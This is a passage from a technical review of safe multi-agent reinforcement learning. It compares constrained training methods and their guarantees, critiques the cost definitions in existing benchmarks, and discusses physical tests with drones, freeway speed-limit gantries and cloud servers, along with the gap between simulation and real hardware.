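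Every violation during training happens in the real world when robots train on physical hardware, keep learning after deployment, or have to relearn because the simulator was wrong. In these cases, a 7% higher return would not justify exceeding a collision budget fivefold.

Methods differ in what they promise about training.

| Method | Claim about safety during training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **MACPO** | every policy meets its limits, given a safe start | theorem about the exact version |
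| **MAFOCOPS** | violations stay below a bound | approximate version of that theorem |
| **SS-MARL** | costs stay near or below the limits | theorem about the exact version, and measured costs |
| **MAPPO-Lagrangian, CMIX** | no guarantee | |
| **Co2PO** | no guarantee | |
| **Shields, HMM** | safe from the first step | an accurate model |

MAFOCOPS's bound is too loose to protect a physical team. It allows the cost to exceed its limit by

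$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max|A_c| \sum_{l=1}^{n} \delta_l,$$

where $A_c$ is the cost advantage and $\delta_l$ is the largest change in agent $l$'s policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their walking tasks, Zhao and colleagues capped the average divergence at 0.0125. Even if that cap held in every state, eight agents could exceed their limit by 1,980 at $\gamma = 0.99$ with a largest cost advantage of 1. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never be more than 100.

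SS-MARL's average costs settled around the limit during training, so some episodes must have exceeded it. Of the methods in the table, only shields and fixed controllers are meant to prevent violations from the first step, and they don't necessarily slow learning. Guo and colleagues report that their fixed controller makes training more stable because the learned planner always faces the same dynamics.

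For a single agent, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an intermediate guarantee. The agent may act unsafely during an initial estimation phase, but every policy it executes afterwards is safe with high probability. The total violation therefore stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent learns. The proof would need changes for a team because the algorithm's final policy is an average of safe policies, and agents that randomise independently cannot always reproduce such an average.

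### The computation behind each update

MACPO is slow partly because its updates are second-order: they use the curvature of the policy's divergence as well as the gradients of reward and cost. For a network with 10,000 parameters, the matrix $H$ describing this curvature has 100 million entries. MACPO avoids inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the answer through repeated multiplications, but it has to do this for each agent in turn. Its recovery steps also slow it down because, according to Zhao and colleagues, they sometimes undo an update and waste the experience used to compute it.

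MAFOCOPS needs only gradients. For each agent, it first works out the ideal new action probabilities, ignoring whether the network can represent them:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $A$ is the reward advantage given earlier agents' updates, $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, and $\tau$ controls how far the policy may move. Suppose both robots at the narrow passage enter half the time. For robot A, entering has a reward advantage of 1.5 and a cost advantage of 0.25, and waiting has the negatives of these values. With $\tau = 2$, robot A's ideal probability of entering rises to 62% if $\lambda = 4$ and falls to 38% if $\lambda = 8$. Ordinary gradient descent then moves the network towards these probabilities, skipping states where the policy has already changed too much.

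With two agents controlling an ant, MAFOCOPS processed 270 frames per second and MACPO processed 218. With eight agents, they processed 115 and 73. Across all measured configurations, MAFOCOPS was 9% to 58% faster. It usually needed less memory, but slightly more in two of the two-agent tasks. Both methods slow down as the team grows because the agents update one after another.

MAPPO-Lagrangian also avoids second-order updates, but Zhao and colleagues had to choose its initial Lagrange multiplier separately for different groups of tasks. They used the same settings for MAFOCOPS on all their walking tasks.

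### Carrying a policy to a larger team

An ordinary policy network has a fixed number of inputs, so a network trained with three agents cannot take in observations of 96. Du and colleagues solve this with a graph neural network, as GCBF+ does. The nodes of the graph are agents, obstacles and goals, and the edges connect each agent to its own goal and to whatever it can perceive or communicate with. The network computes a message $m_{ij}$ for each edge from the two nodes and their relative position and velocity. Agent $i$ then combines its messages:

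$$v_i' = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} w_{ij}\, f(m_{ij}).$$

The learned weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and the weighted sum has the same length however many neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains. Repeating the step brings in information from the neighbours' own neighbours. The critics pool information in the same way, so their size does not depend on team size either. The policy updates are still second-order, like MACPO's, and include a recovery step that can handle several violated constraints at once.

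Du and colleagues tested SS-MARL on teams that had to reach goals among obstacles, counting a run as a success only if every agent arrived. With three agents, SS-MARL succeeded in all 100 test runs and the better version of MACPO in 87. With six agents, SS-MARL succeeded in 93% of runs and MACPO in none. With nine agents, SS-MARL succeeded in 3%.

A policy trained with three agents nevertheless succeeded more than 90% of the time when Du and colleagues used it to control 96 agents without further training. They doubled the length of these episodes to 200 steps, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 3%, but it suggests that training a small team can work better than training a large one from scratch. The test area also grew with the number of agents, which probably made the task easier than it would have been in the original space, since each agent met about as many neighbours as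 it did in training.

It is unclear whether safety carried over as well as success did. Du and colleagues report fewer than five collisions per agent with 96 agents, but the training limit of one collision per 100 steps would allow two in these longer episodes.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) requires separable dynamics, meaning that each agent's actions affect only its own state. This rules out tasks such as carrying a shared payload, where one robot's push moves the load for all of them. In the paper, agents control two types of building. Training one policy for each type took 27 minutes in total, and the same two policies were then used for teams of 7 to 1,000 agents. Execution time grew in proportion to team size, and the agents' separate estimates of the weight on cost converged to a common value.

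### Replacing the team by a distribution

Mean-field methods ignore individual teammates. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, consider $N$ interchangeable agents, each with $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible states and $|\mathcal{U}|$ possible actions. An agent's reward, cost and next state depend on its own state and action, the share of the team in each state and the share taking each action.

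A hundred agents with ten states each have $10^{100}$ joint states, but ten numbers are enough to describe the shares. In an infinite team, chance averages out and the shares change predictably, so a single-agent algorithm can solve the problem for one representative agent. The error from treating a finite team as infinite is of the order

$$e = \frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|} + \sqrt{|\mathcal{U}|}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

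and halving it takes four times as many agents. If the shares taking each action have no influence, the $\sqrt{|\mathcal{U}|}$ term disappears. To keep the finite team within its limit, Mondal and colleagues solve the infinite problem with a limit that is tighter by an amount of the same order.

They also claim that the resulting policy's return is within order $e$ of the best possible, which is false as stated. Suppose many robots each choose once between two roads, and the reward is the share that goes left. The cost is the same share, measured by a sensor that cannot register more than one half, and the limit is one half. Sending everyone left meets the limit and earns 1. If the limit is tightened at all, fewer than half can go left, so the mean-field policy earns less than 0.5 however large the team is. With a suitable cost after the choice is made, the example meets the theorem's other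 conditions. The proof assumes that relaxing a limit brings diminishing gains, as it does for one agent, but this is guaranteed for a team only if its members can randomize together, for example by sharing a coin flip. The loss is unlikely to be large in long tasks, where the team can meet a slightly tighter limit by lowering its cost at a single late step. The guarantee that the finite team meets its limit does not depend on this assumption.

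The theorem also requires the agents to have very little influence on each other. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the terms that measure how strongly transitions and policies respond to the shares must total less than about 0.01. This condition may be stricter than necessary. Mondal and colleagues' experiment, in which firms decide whether to invest in product quality, does not meet it, but the error still shrank as the number of firms grew, and costs stayed within the limit.

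Interchangeable agents also have to follow the same policy, which can greatly reduce their reward. If the robots at the passage could not tell which end they were at, both would enter with the same probability $p$. Under a budget of 0.1 collisions, their reward would be at most $4\sqrt{0.1} \approx 1.26$, compared with 3.1 if they could use different policies.

The limit applies only to the average discounted cost over the whole team. Among 1,000 robots, one robot's crash adds at most 0.001 to that average. Mean-field methods are therefore better suited to shared budgets, such as money or energy, than to collision avoidance. Mondal and colleagues leave limits on the cost at each moment to future work.

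### Which costs have fallen

Recent work has made more progress on computation than on reward or exploration. First-order updates are faster, and a policy trained with a few agents can sometimes control a hundred or more. The largest reductions in computation depend on agents being similar and interacting only weakly or locally, so these methods help least with tasks such as carrying a payload together.

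Agents that learn about danger by trial and error can still become too cautious. Co2PO reduces this problem by tolerating violations during training. In Aydeniz and colleagues' rover task, bonuses for new observations help agents explore without random movements. Shields can let agents explore with few or no violations, but they need an accurate model and have so far done this mostly in small teams. None of these methods offers both free exploration and reliable safety for physical robots that learn without such a model.

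## Why the problem was studied late, and what its benchmarks measure

Nearly all the learning algorithms described so far date from 2021 or later. Gu and colleagues wrote in October 2021 that safe multi-agent learning "has not been rigorously studied", and in 2024 Gu, Huang and colleagues still found "merely a few studies" of it.

In absolute terms, the 2024 claim is out of date. At least nine papers on constrained or shielded teams are dated 2026, and a systematic search would probably find more. Those from October include SafeDiSTL from Zheng and colleagues, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* by Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in which agents learn mostly inside a learned simulator.

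The field is still small compared with single-agent research. Kushwaha and colleagues, in their survey of April 2026, describe safe learning for one agent as relatively well studied and the multi-agent version as "a young research area" that still lacks a comprehensive survey. There is a similar imbalance in software. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared algorithms on 54 simulated tasks, only eight of which had several agents. They tested eight constrained algorithms for single agents and two for teams, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Papers by Shmueli and Shperberg and by Zheng and colleagues still used those two as their constrained baselines in October 2026. Researchers have proposed many methods since 2021, but few have become standard.

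### Constrained teams under other names

Whether there were few studies in 2021 depends on which methods one counts. In their review of earlier work, Gu and colleagues name two model-free learning methods for constrained teams, CMIX and Safe Dec-PG. In Safe Dec-PG, by Lu and colleagues, neighbouring agents penalise violations and have to agree on shared policy parameters. Gu and colleagues also cover barrier functions and model predictive shielding, but set them aside as robotics methods that rely on supervised learning or on specific assumptions about the dynamics. They do not mention the shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues or the safety layer of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, both from 2021.

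Other fields had started much earlier. Altman set out the constrained Markov decision process in 1999 and published work on constrained Markov games with Adam Shwartz in 2000, two decades before Gu and colleagues gave their formulation the same name. In control theory, Borrmann, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt published *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* in 2015. Operations researchers and planners had studied teams that share a limited resource or a limited amount of risk, as in Ono and Williams's market. By 2021 there was enough of this work for de Nijs and colleagues to publish a taxonomy of constrained multi-agent decision processes.

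Much of the older work assumes a known model, so the agents plan their behaviour instead of learning it. An engineer with reliable equations for a swarm of drones, for example, could already use these methods. The 2021 claim is therefore fair for teams that learn under explicit constraints, but not for constrained teams in general.

### Explanations for the late start

A common explanation for the delay is that multi-agent learning developed on games, where failure does no real harm. This may explain why safety was not the first concern in either multi-agent or single-agent learning, but not why it was studied later for teams, since both fields developed on games. In a standard multi-agent test, agents control allied units in battles from the video game StarCraft. Destroyed units return for the next battle, and the usual version of the test has no safety cost, so Shmueli and Shperberg had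 to construct one by counting casualties. Single-agent researchers also used games, such as those of the Atari console, but they had a first set of safety tests, AI Safety Gridworlds, in 2017.

Gu and colleagues blame the late start on the lack of a public benchmark, which made it hard to compare methods or to tell whether a technique designed for one kind of robot would work elsewhere. The lack was less of an obstacle to starting work, since Liu and colleagues tested CMIX on tasks they set up themselves. It was also partly a result of low interest, because researchers build a benchmark when enough of them want to work on a problem. Research grew after 2021, but Gu and colleagues released their benchmarks and algorithms together, so the growth can't be clearly attributed to the benchmarks.

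Another explanation, which fits MACPO well, is that single-agent theory did not carry over to teams. MACPO extends constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a single-agent method from 2017. In a team, several agents can each make a safe change and still break a limit together. To solve this, MACPO needs the identity that splits a team's advantage into one term per agent, which Kuba and colleagues published in August 2021, and their method of updating agents in turn, which followed in September. MACPO appeared in October, with Kuba as one of its two lead authors.

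The explanation is less convincing for methods that penalize violations, because researchers could apply these to teams without new theory. The duality gap cannot have deterred them either, since the proofs that independent agents can face one date from 2023 and 2024.

A simpler explanation is that the basic methods for teams also appeared late. The table compares the dates of some basic tools with those of their safe versions.

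| | Basic version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust-region method, one agent** | 2015 | 2017 |
| **Trust-region method, teams** | September 2021 | October 2021 |
| **Test suite, one agent** | 2016 (OpenAI Gym) | 2019 (Safety Gym) |
| **Test suite, teams** | 2020 (Multi-Agent MuJoCo) | 2021 (Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo) |

In both cases, the safe version followed the basic one sooner for teams than for single agents. Two cases are not much evidence, and one of the gaps was shorter because Kuba helped develop both team methods. Still, the dates suggest that researchers took up safety in teams soon after they had methods that could train teams.

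### What the benchmarks count as a cost

Gu and colleagues built their two suites by adding hazards and costs to existing simulations. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses walking and running robots, and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite uses robot arms. In both, each agent controls some of a robot's joints. The multi-agent tasks that Ji and colleagues compared also split a robot's joints among agents, but they have a speed limit instead of hazards.

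| Task | Number of agents | A step costs 1 if | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant in a corridor** | 2 or 4 | the body is within 1.8 m of a wall or has toppled over | 0.2 |
| **Longer ant in a corridor** | 2, 3 or 6 | the body is within 1.8 m of a wall or has toppled over | 1, or 10 with angled walls |
| **Half-cheetah with bombs** | 2, 3 or 6 | the body is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| **Two arms fitting a peg into a hole** | 2 or 14 | the peg enters a forbidden area | 30 |
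| **Safety-Gymnasium, eight robots** | 2 to 6 | the robot exceeds a speed limit | 25 |

Robosuite also has tasks in which 2, 4 or 8 agents lift or stack an object. A step has a cost of 1 if the gripper comes within 2 centimetres of the table.

The limits are hard to compare because costs are totaled differently. Gu and colleagues limit the discounted total, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a limit of 30 allows the peg to be in the forbidden area for 30% of the discounted time, and the ant's limit of 0.2 allows 0.2%. Ji and colleagues report the undiscounted cost of each episode, so their limit of 25 allows speeding on 25 steps, or 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

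The limit of 25 has become a convention. Patel and Truong used it for Co2PO, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used it in *CRAX*, a newer suite of single-agent safety tasks. CRAX applies the same limit to running too fast, touching the ground with a restricted leg and hitting an obstacle. A robot that exceeds a speed limit for 25 steps may do no harm, but 25 collisions between warehouse robots would be a disaster. A policy that meets the limit is therefore safe only by the benchmark's definition, and the acceptable number of violations on a real site depends on how much harm each one causes.

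### Many agents in one body

These tasks are still a difficult test, because a robot's joints are physically connected, so each agent's action immediately changes how the whole body moves, and the agents have to learn together while all their policies are changing. Gu and colleagues also argue that dividing a robot this way has practical uses, since engineers can quickly assemble modular robots for different tasks, and separate controllers could keep working when communication between the joints fails.

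A robot with one body can usually have one controller, and the half-cheetah results suggest that this works better. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a single agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier scored 3,025 with no speeding. Under MAPPO-Lagrangian, two agents scored 1,751 and six scored 1,439, also with almost no speeding. The comparison is rough, because the training methods differ in more than the number of agents. Some of the gap is also unrelated to safety, since without constraints the team scored only 72% of what the single agent did. A team's score on such a task therefore partly measures how well the agents compensate for the designers' decision to split control of the robot among them.

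Agents that control parts of one body also share every accident. If the ant touches a wall, all its agents incur the cost, and none gains at another's expense. They rarely have to settle which of them waits, as two robots at a narrow passage do. They can also share sensor readings by wire, while separate vehicles have to rely on radio or on what each can see.

The two-arm task comes closest to separate machines that endanger each other. In one version, two agents control seven joints each, which is consistent with one agent per arm. The cost depends on the peg's position relative to the hole, and therefore on both arms. But the arms succeed by bringing the peg and hole together, whereas vehicles usually have to stay apart.

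### Easy limits and idle robots

Speed limits also seem to be among the easier constraints. Ji and colleagues tested single agents on velocity tasks, where a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and on navigation tasks, where it had to reach goals, push boxes, press buttons or circle an area while avoiding hazards or staying within bounds. In their main comparison, CPO met its cost limit on all six velocity tasks but on only 8 of the 20 navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues link the less stable navigation results to the greater randomness of those tasks. Their comparison of team algorithms used only velocity tasks, so it covers the kind of constraint that single agents already handled well. Robots sharing a warehouse face a problem more like navigation, and a harder one, because each robot must avoid others that are also learning.

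A low cost can also mean that the agents have hardly learned the task, because a robot that barely moves cannot break a speed limit. Shmueli and Shperberg compared their method, CA-MAMBA, with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on velocity tasks, giving each the same amount of experience. All three ended within the limit and would look equal on that measure alone, but CA-MAMBA earned between 2.8 and 12 times as much reward as the other two.

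In StarCraft, where the cost is casualties, agents can avoid it by not fighting. Shmueli and Shperberg varied the Lagrange multiplier on casualties in one battle scenario. When the multiplier gave casualties the same weight as reward, the agents lost less than half as many units as agents that ignored casualties, and won more often. At five times that value, they avoided combat and won no battles.

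### Separate bodies

Some tasks give the agents separate bodies, but this alone does not test whether they can avoid harming one another. In StarCraft, the units are separate, but the danger comes from the enemy. Limits on casualties were still harder to meet than speed limits. With equal experience, no method met a limit of zero casualties, and CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 looser limits.

Safety-Gymnasium also includes tasks in which one robotic hand throws a ball to another. The hands are separate machines that several agents can control, but the safety constraint applies to the joints of a forefinger. In one version, a joint that can turn 20 degrees either way must stay within 10 degrees. This is not a team constraint, because an agent can check it without knowing what the other hand is doing.

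To test agents that can get in each other's way, researchers have mostly designed their own tasks, such as Aydeniz and colleagues' rovers and Zheng and colleagues' shared package. High scores on one-body tasks have not reliably carried over to tasks like these. MACPO had near-zero costs on Gu and colleagues' robots but never delivered the package, and Co2PO stayed within its cost budget with one running robot but exceeded it on two of the three tasks with separate robots. Designing a new task for each paper also lets researchers choose one that suits their method, and others can't easily compare the results.

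A standard test for separate machines would need a cost that depends on the positions of at least two of them, and goals that sometimes require one machine to wait for another. It would also need to report completed tasks alongside violations, so that standing still does not count as success. Harmful events such as collisions should have a separate limit from brief, reversible ones such as speeding. Researchers could build such a test from existing software. Tomilin and colleagues list 21 popular benchmarks for reinforcement learning, and the two they label as multi-agent, JaxMARL and VMAS, have no safety costs. VMAS already simulates teams moving in two dimensions, so adding a collision cost should take modest work.

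Both suites run on graphics processors, which would also make experiments faster to repeat. Training on CRAX is up to 200 times faster than on comparable safety benchmarks that use ordinary processors, and Tomilin and colleagues used this speed to measure how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. The uncertainty in their results fell quickly as the number of runs rose to five and slowly after that, and they chose to use ten. The experiments with Co2PO and with contracts between shields used three runs.

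## What has been tried on physical systems

Simulated runs can be used to compare algorithms, but not to check whether the simulator left out something important. Gu and colleagues (2024), who attributed the shortage of real-world multi-agent systems to a lack of safety, tested their methods on robots as well as in simulation. Their framework uses soft constraints, which generally penalize violations rather than forbid them. It can be added to existing algorithms for cooperative games and doesn't require users to tune the safety bounds by hand.

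This would be a practical advantage on real robots. A badly chosen limit does little harm in a simulator, but on hardware it can break a robot or force another round of trials.

Gu and colleagues also investigated the sim-to-real gap and report a better balance between reward and safety than several strong baselines. This is a weaker claim than zero violations, because a team can have the best balance and still break its safety limits. But their work goes further than *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, which was motivated by real-world control but took all its results from three simulated benchmarks.

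### Drones in a small space

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL, their epigraph-form algorithm, on Crazyflies, which are small research quadcopters. In the first task, three drones without preassigned goals had to fly through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals on the other side. In the second, two drones had to keep a moving target drone in sight while staying out of a zone around it. The target flew a figure of eight among obstacles that blocked the view. In both tasks, the drones also had to avoid each other and the obstacles.

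The baseline was model predictive control, a standard engineering method that uses a model of the dynamics to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then replans. In the central version, one planner controlled all the drones. In the separate version, each drone planned for itself and assumed the others would keep their current velocity. For each method, the drones flew every task from 16 random starting positions.

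| | Def-MARL | Central planner | Central planner, goals assigned | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corridor, successful flights out of 16** | 16 | 0 | 14 | 10 (goals assigned) |
| **Inspection, safe flights out of 16** | 16 | 16 | not tested | 7 |
| **Inspection, average time steps with the target out of sight** | 85.5 | 206 | not tested | 251 |

The central planner failed every corridor flight because it left behind every drone except the one nearest the goals. When Zhang and colleagues assigned each drone a goal, the planner succeeded in 14 flights, and the remaining difference from Def-MARL could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that Def-MARL's drones coordinated without assigned goals. They learned to cross the corridor one at a time, as the two robots at the narrow passage needed to do. In the inspection task, they waited on either side of the obstacles and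 took turns watching the target.

Zhang and colleagues then put seven drones, all they had, through the same corridor without enlarging the space. All nine flights succeeded.

The same group had earlier tested GCBF+, its learned barrier function, on drones. In the main test, the drones started in a circle and each swapped places with the one opposite, so all their paths crossed near the middle. Zhang and colleagues flew up to eight drones this way, and repeated the test 32 times with six drones without a collision. They also flew six drones around large fixed obstacles, succeeding in all eight runs. In another test, a person carried a drone on a tripod through the flight area as an unpredictable obstacle, and the other drones kept clear of it. Finally, four drones took off from four moving ground robots and landed on the robots opposite.

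These flights show that the policies can work on physical drones, but there were too few to establish a low accident rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% if 16 flights out of 16 are safe, and as high as 9% if 32 out of 32 are. Showing that fewer than one flight in a thousand fails would take about 3,000 flights without a failure.

The set-up also made the task easier than it would be outdoors. Four base stations in the flight area let the drones determine their positions, and a laptop ran the learned policies 50 times a second and sent commands by radio. The GCBF+ drones had no lidar, the laser sensor whose readings their policy uses as input, so the program calculated the readings a lidar would have given from each drone's position. For Def-MARL, the laptop imitated separate decision-makers by giving each policy only its own drone's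 local information. This tests whether local information is enough, but not whether the drones could exchange it by radio in time.

In the Def-MARL flights, Zhang and colleagues also gave the drones a safety radius larger than their actual size, so the separate planners' violations in the corridor were intrusions into this margin, not physical collisions. The margin protects the equipment and absorbs small errors, but it takes up space that a crowded warehouse may not have.

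### Speed limits on a freeway

A group mostly at Vanderbilt University, separate from the one that flew the drones, has run a much larger system on a public road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that sets the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The system went live on 8 March 2024 and was still running when the group reported on it that July. In its first weeks, it made about 10 million decisions, affecting about 8 million trips.

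Each gantry is an agent, and every 30 seconds it chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It observes traffic speed and density at its own sensor and the next one upstream, and the limit that the next gantry downstream is due to show. All the gantries use the same policy. The reward encourages high limits when traffic flows freely, low limits in congestion, and a gradual slow-down ahead of a queue. Zhang and colleagues call the problem cooperative, but it isn't strictly a cooperative game because each agent has its own reward.

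They brought the policy to the road in four stages.

1. They trained eight agents with unconstrained MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch, and then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 gantries.
2. They added fixed rules to block or correct speed limits that the authorities would not accept.
3. They fed the system live traffic data without letting it control the signs.
4. They connected it to the signs.

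The most important rule is a team constraint. When traffic is slowing, the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next, so drivers may see 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. The program enforces this by having the gantries choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream. If that gantry chooses 40, an action mask restricts the next one upstream to 30, 40 or 50. Choosing in order turns the team constraint into a simple restriction on each agent, just as B could avoid a crash at the passage if A announced its choice first.

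Three more rules correct the limits after the policy has chosen them. Speed matching keeps the signs close to the speed of traffic. For example, if the policy chooses 30 mph while traffic is moving at 43 mph, the sign shows 50 mph if the 10 mph rule allows it. The second rule lowers any limit above the legal maximum for that stretch. The third, called debounce, removes a brief rise between two lower limits, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50. The traffic centre's own software checks the result before posting it, and a human operator monitors the road.

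These rules can interfere with one another. Suppose one gantry is set to show 60 mph, so the mask lets the next one upstream show 70. If the legal maximum at the first gantry is 55, the program lowers its limit to 55 after applying the mask, and drivers see a drop of 15 mph. As the rules are written, only the traffic centre's check would catch this.

The table shows the average daily share of decisions that needed no correction after the mask, and the shares that two of the rules changed. It excludes the ten gantries with a lower legal maximum, where the program constantly corrects the policy in free-flowing traffic.

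| | No correction after the mask (%) | Speed matching (%) | Debounce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Westbound, all day** | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| **Westbound, morning peak** | 93.1 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| **Eastbound, all day** | 97.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| **Eastbound, afternoon peak** | 86.6 | 11.8 | 1.6 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the highest figure and conclude that the rules are needed only a small part of the time. But the all-day averages include many quiet hours, when 70 mph is the obvious choice. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the signs matter most, the rules changed more than one decision in eight. The first column also counts the policy and its mask together, so it doesn't show how often the policy alone would have broken the 10 mph rule.

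Zhang and colleagues report how the signs behaved and leave the effect on standard measures of safety and traffic performance to later work. The deployment therefore shows that a jointly trained policy can run for weeks within an authority's rules, but it does not show that the policy prevents crashes.

### Learned vehicles without a learned team

In November 2022, also on Interstate 24, the CIRCLES consortium ran a test that put learned controllers on 100 vehicles to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes it as the largest field test of its kind as of 2023. The developers scaled up single-agent algorithms instead of training the vehicles as a team, so the test is not evidence that joint learning works on the road.

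An older experiment, *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), trained a policy in simulation for vehicles approaching a roundabout, then transferred it to a miniature physical city without further training. A single network controlled the acceleration of at most two vehicles at a time, one from each of two entrances. The others followed a fixed car-following rule until they reached the front of the queue. The program also kept the speed of each network-controlled vehicle between zero and the local maximum. Because one central controller chose for both vehicles, the experiment avoided the difficulty of coordinating vehicles that choose independently.

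### Cloud servers and buildings

Cloud providers often sell more computing capacity than they have, a practice called oversubscription, because customers rarely use everything they pay for at the same time. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply multi-agent learning to oversubscription in *Learning Cooperative Oversubscription for Cloud by Chance-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with a limit on the probability of breaking a safety constraint. They argue that existing methods are too conservative because those methods ignore how different customers' usage patterns complement each other.

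Suppose a server has 100 processor cores, and the provider sells 70 to each of two customers. Each customer uses 30 most of the time and all 70 in one hour out of ten. The server runs out of cores only when both customers are busy. This happens in 1% of hours if their busy hours are independent, in 10% if they are always busy at the same time, and never if their busy hours don't overlap. A rule that considers each customer separately cannot distinguish these cases.

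A probability limit suits this problem better than it suits collisions, since an overloaded server usually slows down and recovers. But the method may still be hard to put into service. *COIN* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by many of the same researchers, describes conventional reinforcement learning as difficult to deploy on real systems and instead uses imitation learning, in which a program learns from examples of good decisions. The researchers had a reason to stress the old method's drawbacks, since they were arguing for a new one, but they also knew the problem well. Their switch suggests that the 2023 method had not become routine practice.

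Buildings that share a connection to the power grid present a similar problem. Each building tries to lower its energy bill and keep its occupants comfortable, but together they can push the voltage at the shared connection outside its limits. Tabas and colleagues based their formulation on this problem but tested it only in a simple simulation. They assume that the buildings can't communicate in real time, because even smart meters typically exchange information with the utility only a few times a day.

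### Where the simulator and the machine differ

Delay is one of several causes of the sim-to-real gap. The two robots that approached each other, each at 4 m/s, could stop with 2 metres between them. If both react a quarter of a second late, each travels another metre and they collide.

Sensor errors also reduce the margin. If each robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the true gap between two robots can be 20 centimetres smaller than the estimated gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Def-MARL does not account for noise, communication delays or disturbances to the drones' motion.

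Physical contact is another cause. How a pushed box moves depends on friction and on exactly where the robot touches it, and simulators have to approximate both. Simulators may also leave out the consequences of collisions. In the GCBF+ simulations, agents that collided kept moving, whereas real drones might fall and block or hit others.

The behaviour of other machines is even harder to model. In the drone tests, the separate planners' predictions were wrong whenever another drone turned or slowed down. Def-MARL's drones had trained together, so each had learned to act alongside teammates that behaved much like the real ones. This advantage disappears if somebody adds a drone with a different policy.

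Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the simulator and the freeway by taking ten samples of 1,000 observations from each and comparing them using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the observations in one sample must move to match those in another. Traffic on the road varied from day to day, but the distance between road and simulator was larger than the distances within either group. The policy had also trained on sensor data that arrived every minute, while the road's sensors reported every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider the policy robust to this mismatch because the rules rarely had to correct its output. This shows that the policy still produced acceptable limits, but not that they were the best limits for real traffic.

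One way to reduce the gap between simulation and hardware is to let the learned policy choose accelerations and leave the motors to an ordinary onboard controller, as in the drone flights. For GCBF+, the laptop used the simple model from training to calculate where each drone should be 50 milliseconds later, and the onboard controller steered it there. As long as the controller steered accurately, the drone moved much like the one in the simulator.

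Another way is to make the simulator less predictable, so that the policy doesn't depend on exact conditions. Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier field experiments reports that, at the miniature roundabout, adding random noise to the observations and actions during training cut travel time by 5% compared with a policy trained without noise. In a later experiment in the same review, a policy trained against an adversary instead of random noise did better.

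### How errors spread through a team

A team has more chances to go wrong than a single robot. Suppose that, in any time step, each robot has a 0.1% chance of doing something that it would not have done in the simulator, independently of the others. Over 100 steps, one robot behaves as it did in training throughout about 90% of runs. For seven robots, the corresponding figure is

$$0.999^{7 \times 100} \approx 0.50.$$

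The other half of the runs aren't necessarily unsafe, but each contains at least one departure from what the team practised.

The number of pairs that can collide grows even faster. Three drones form 3 pairs, seven form 21, and 100 form 4,950. If every pair had an independent 0.1% chance of colliding in a run, the chance of at least one collision would be 0.3% with three drones, 2.1% with seven, and over 99% with 100. In a large space, most pairs never meet. But even if each of the 100 drones came close to only six others, there would be 300 relevant pairs and a 26% chance of a collision, which is still far too high.

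These calculations treat errors as independent, but one robot's error often causes another's. If a drone drifts into its neighbour's path, the neighbour swerves, and a third drone has to react to a movement it may never have seen in training. Each robot's response can take the team further from familiar situations. A robot working alone can also end up in situations unlike those in its training, but its surroundings don't usually respond with learned behaviour of their own.

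Delays with a common cause are more dangerous than isolated ones. If the laptop that runs all the drones' policies stalls for half a second, every drone is late at once. In the braking example, a robot that reacts late is in less danger if the one coming towards it brakes on time, but a shared delay would make both late.

Fast communication can reduce the problem by letting agents choose in order, so that they don't have to predict their neighbours' choices. This is practical for the freeway gantries, with one decision every 30 seconds. Drones that choose 50 times a second have only 20 milliseconds per decision, which leaves little time for a chain of messages.

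### Few machines, or mistakes that do little harm

The jointly trained teams whose members could hit each other were small, with at most eight drones or two vehicles running learned policies, and they moved in prepared spaces. The freeway system has 67 agents, but they are speed-limit signs and cannot collide. A poorly chosen limit affects traffic only through drivers, who can see the road and often ignore the sign. Zhang and colleagues assumed in training that only 5% of drivers would comply.

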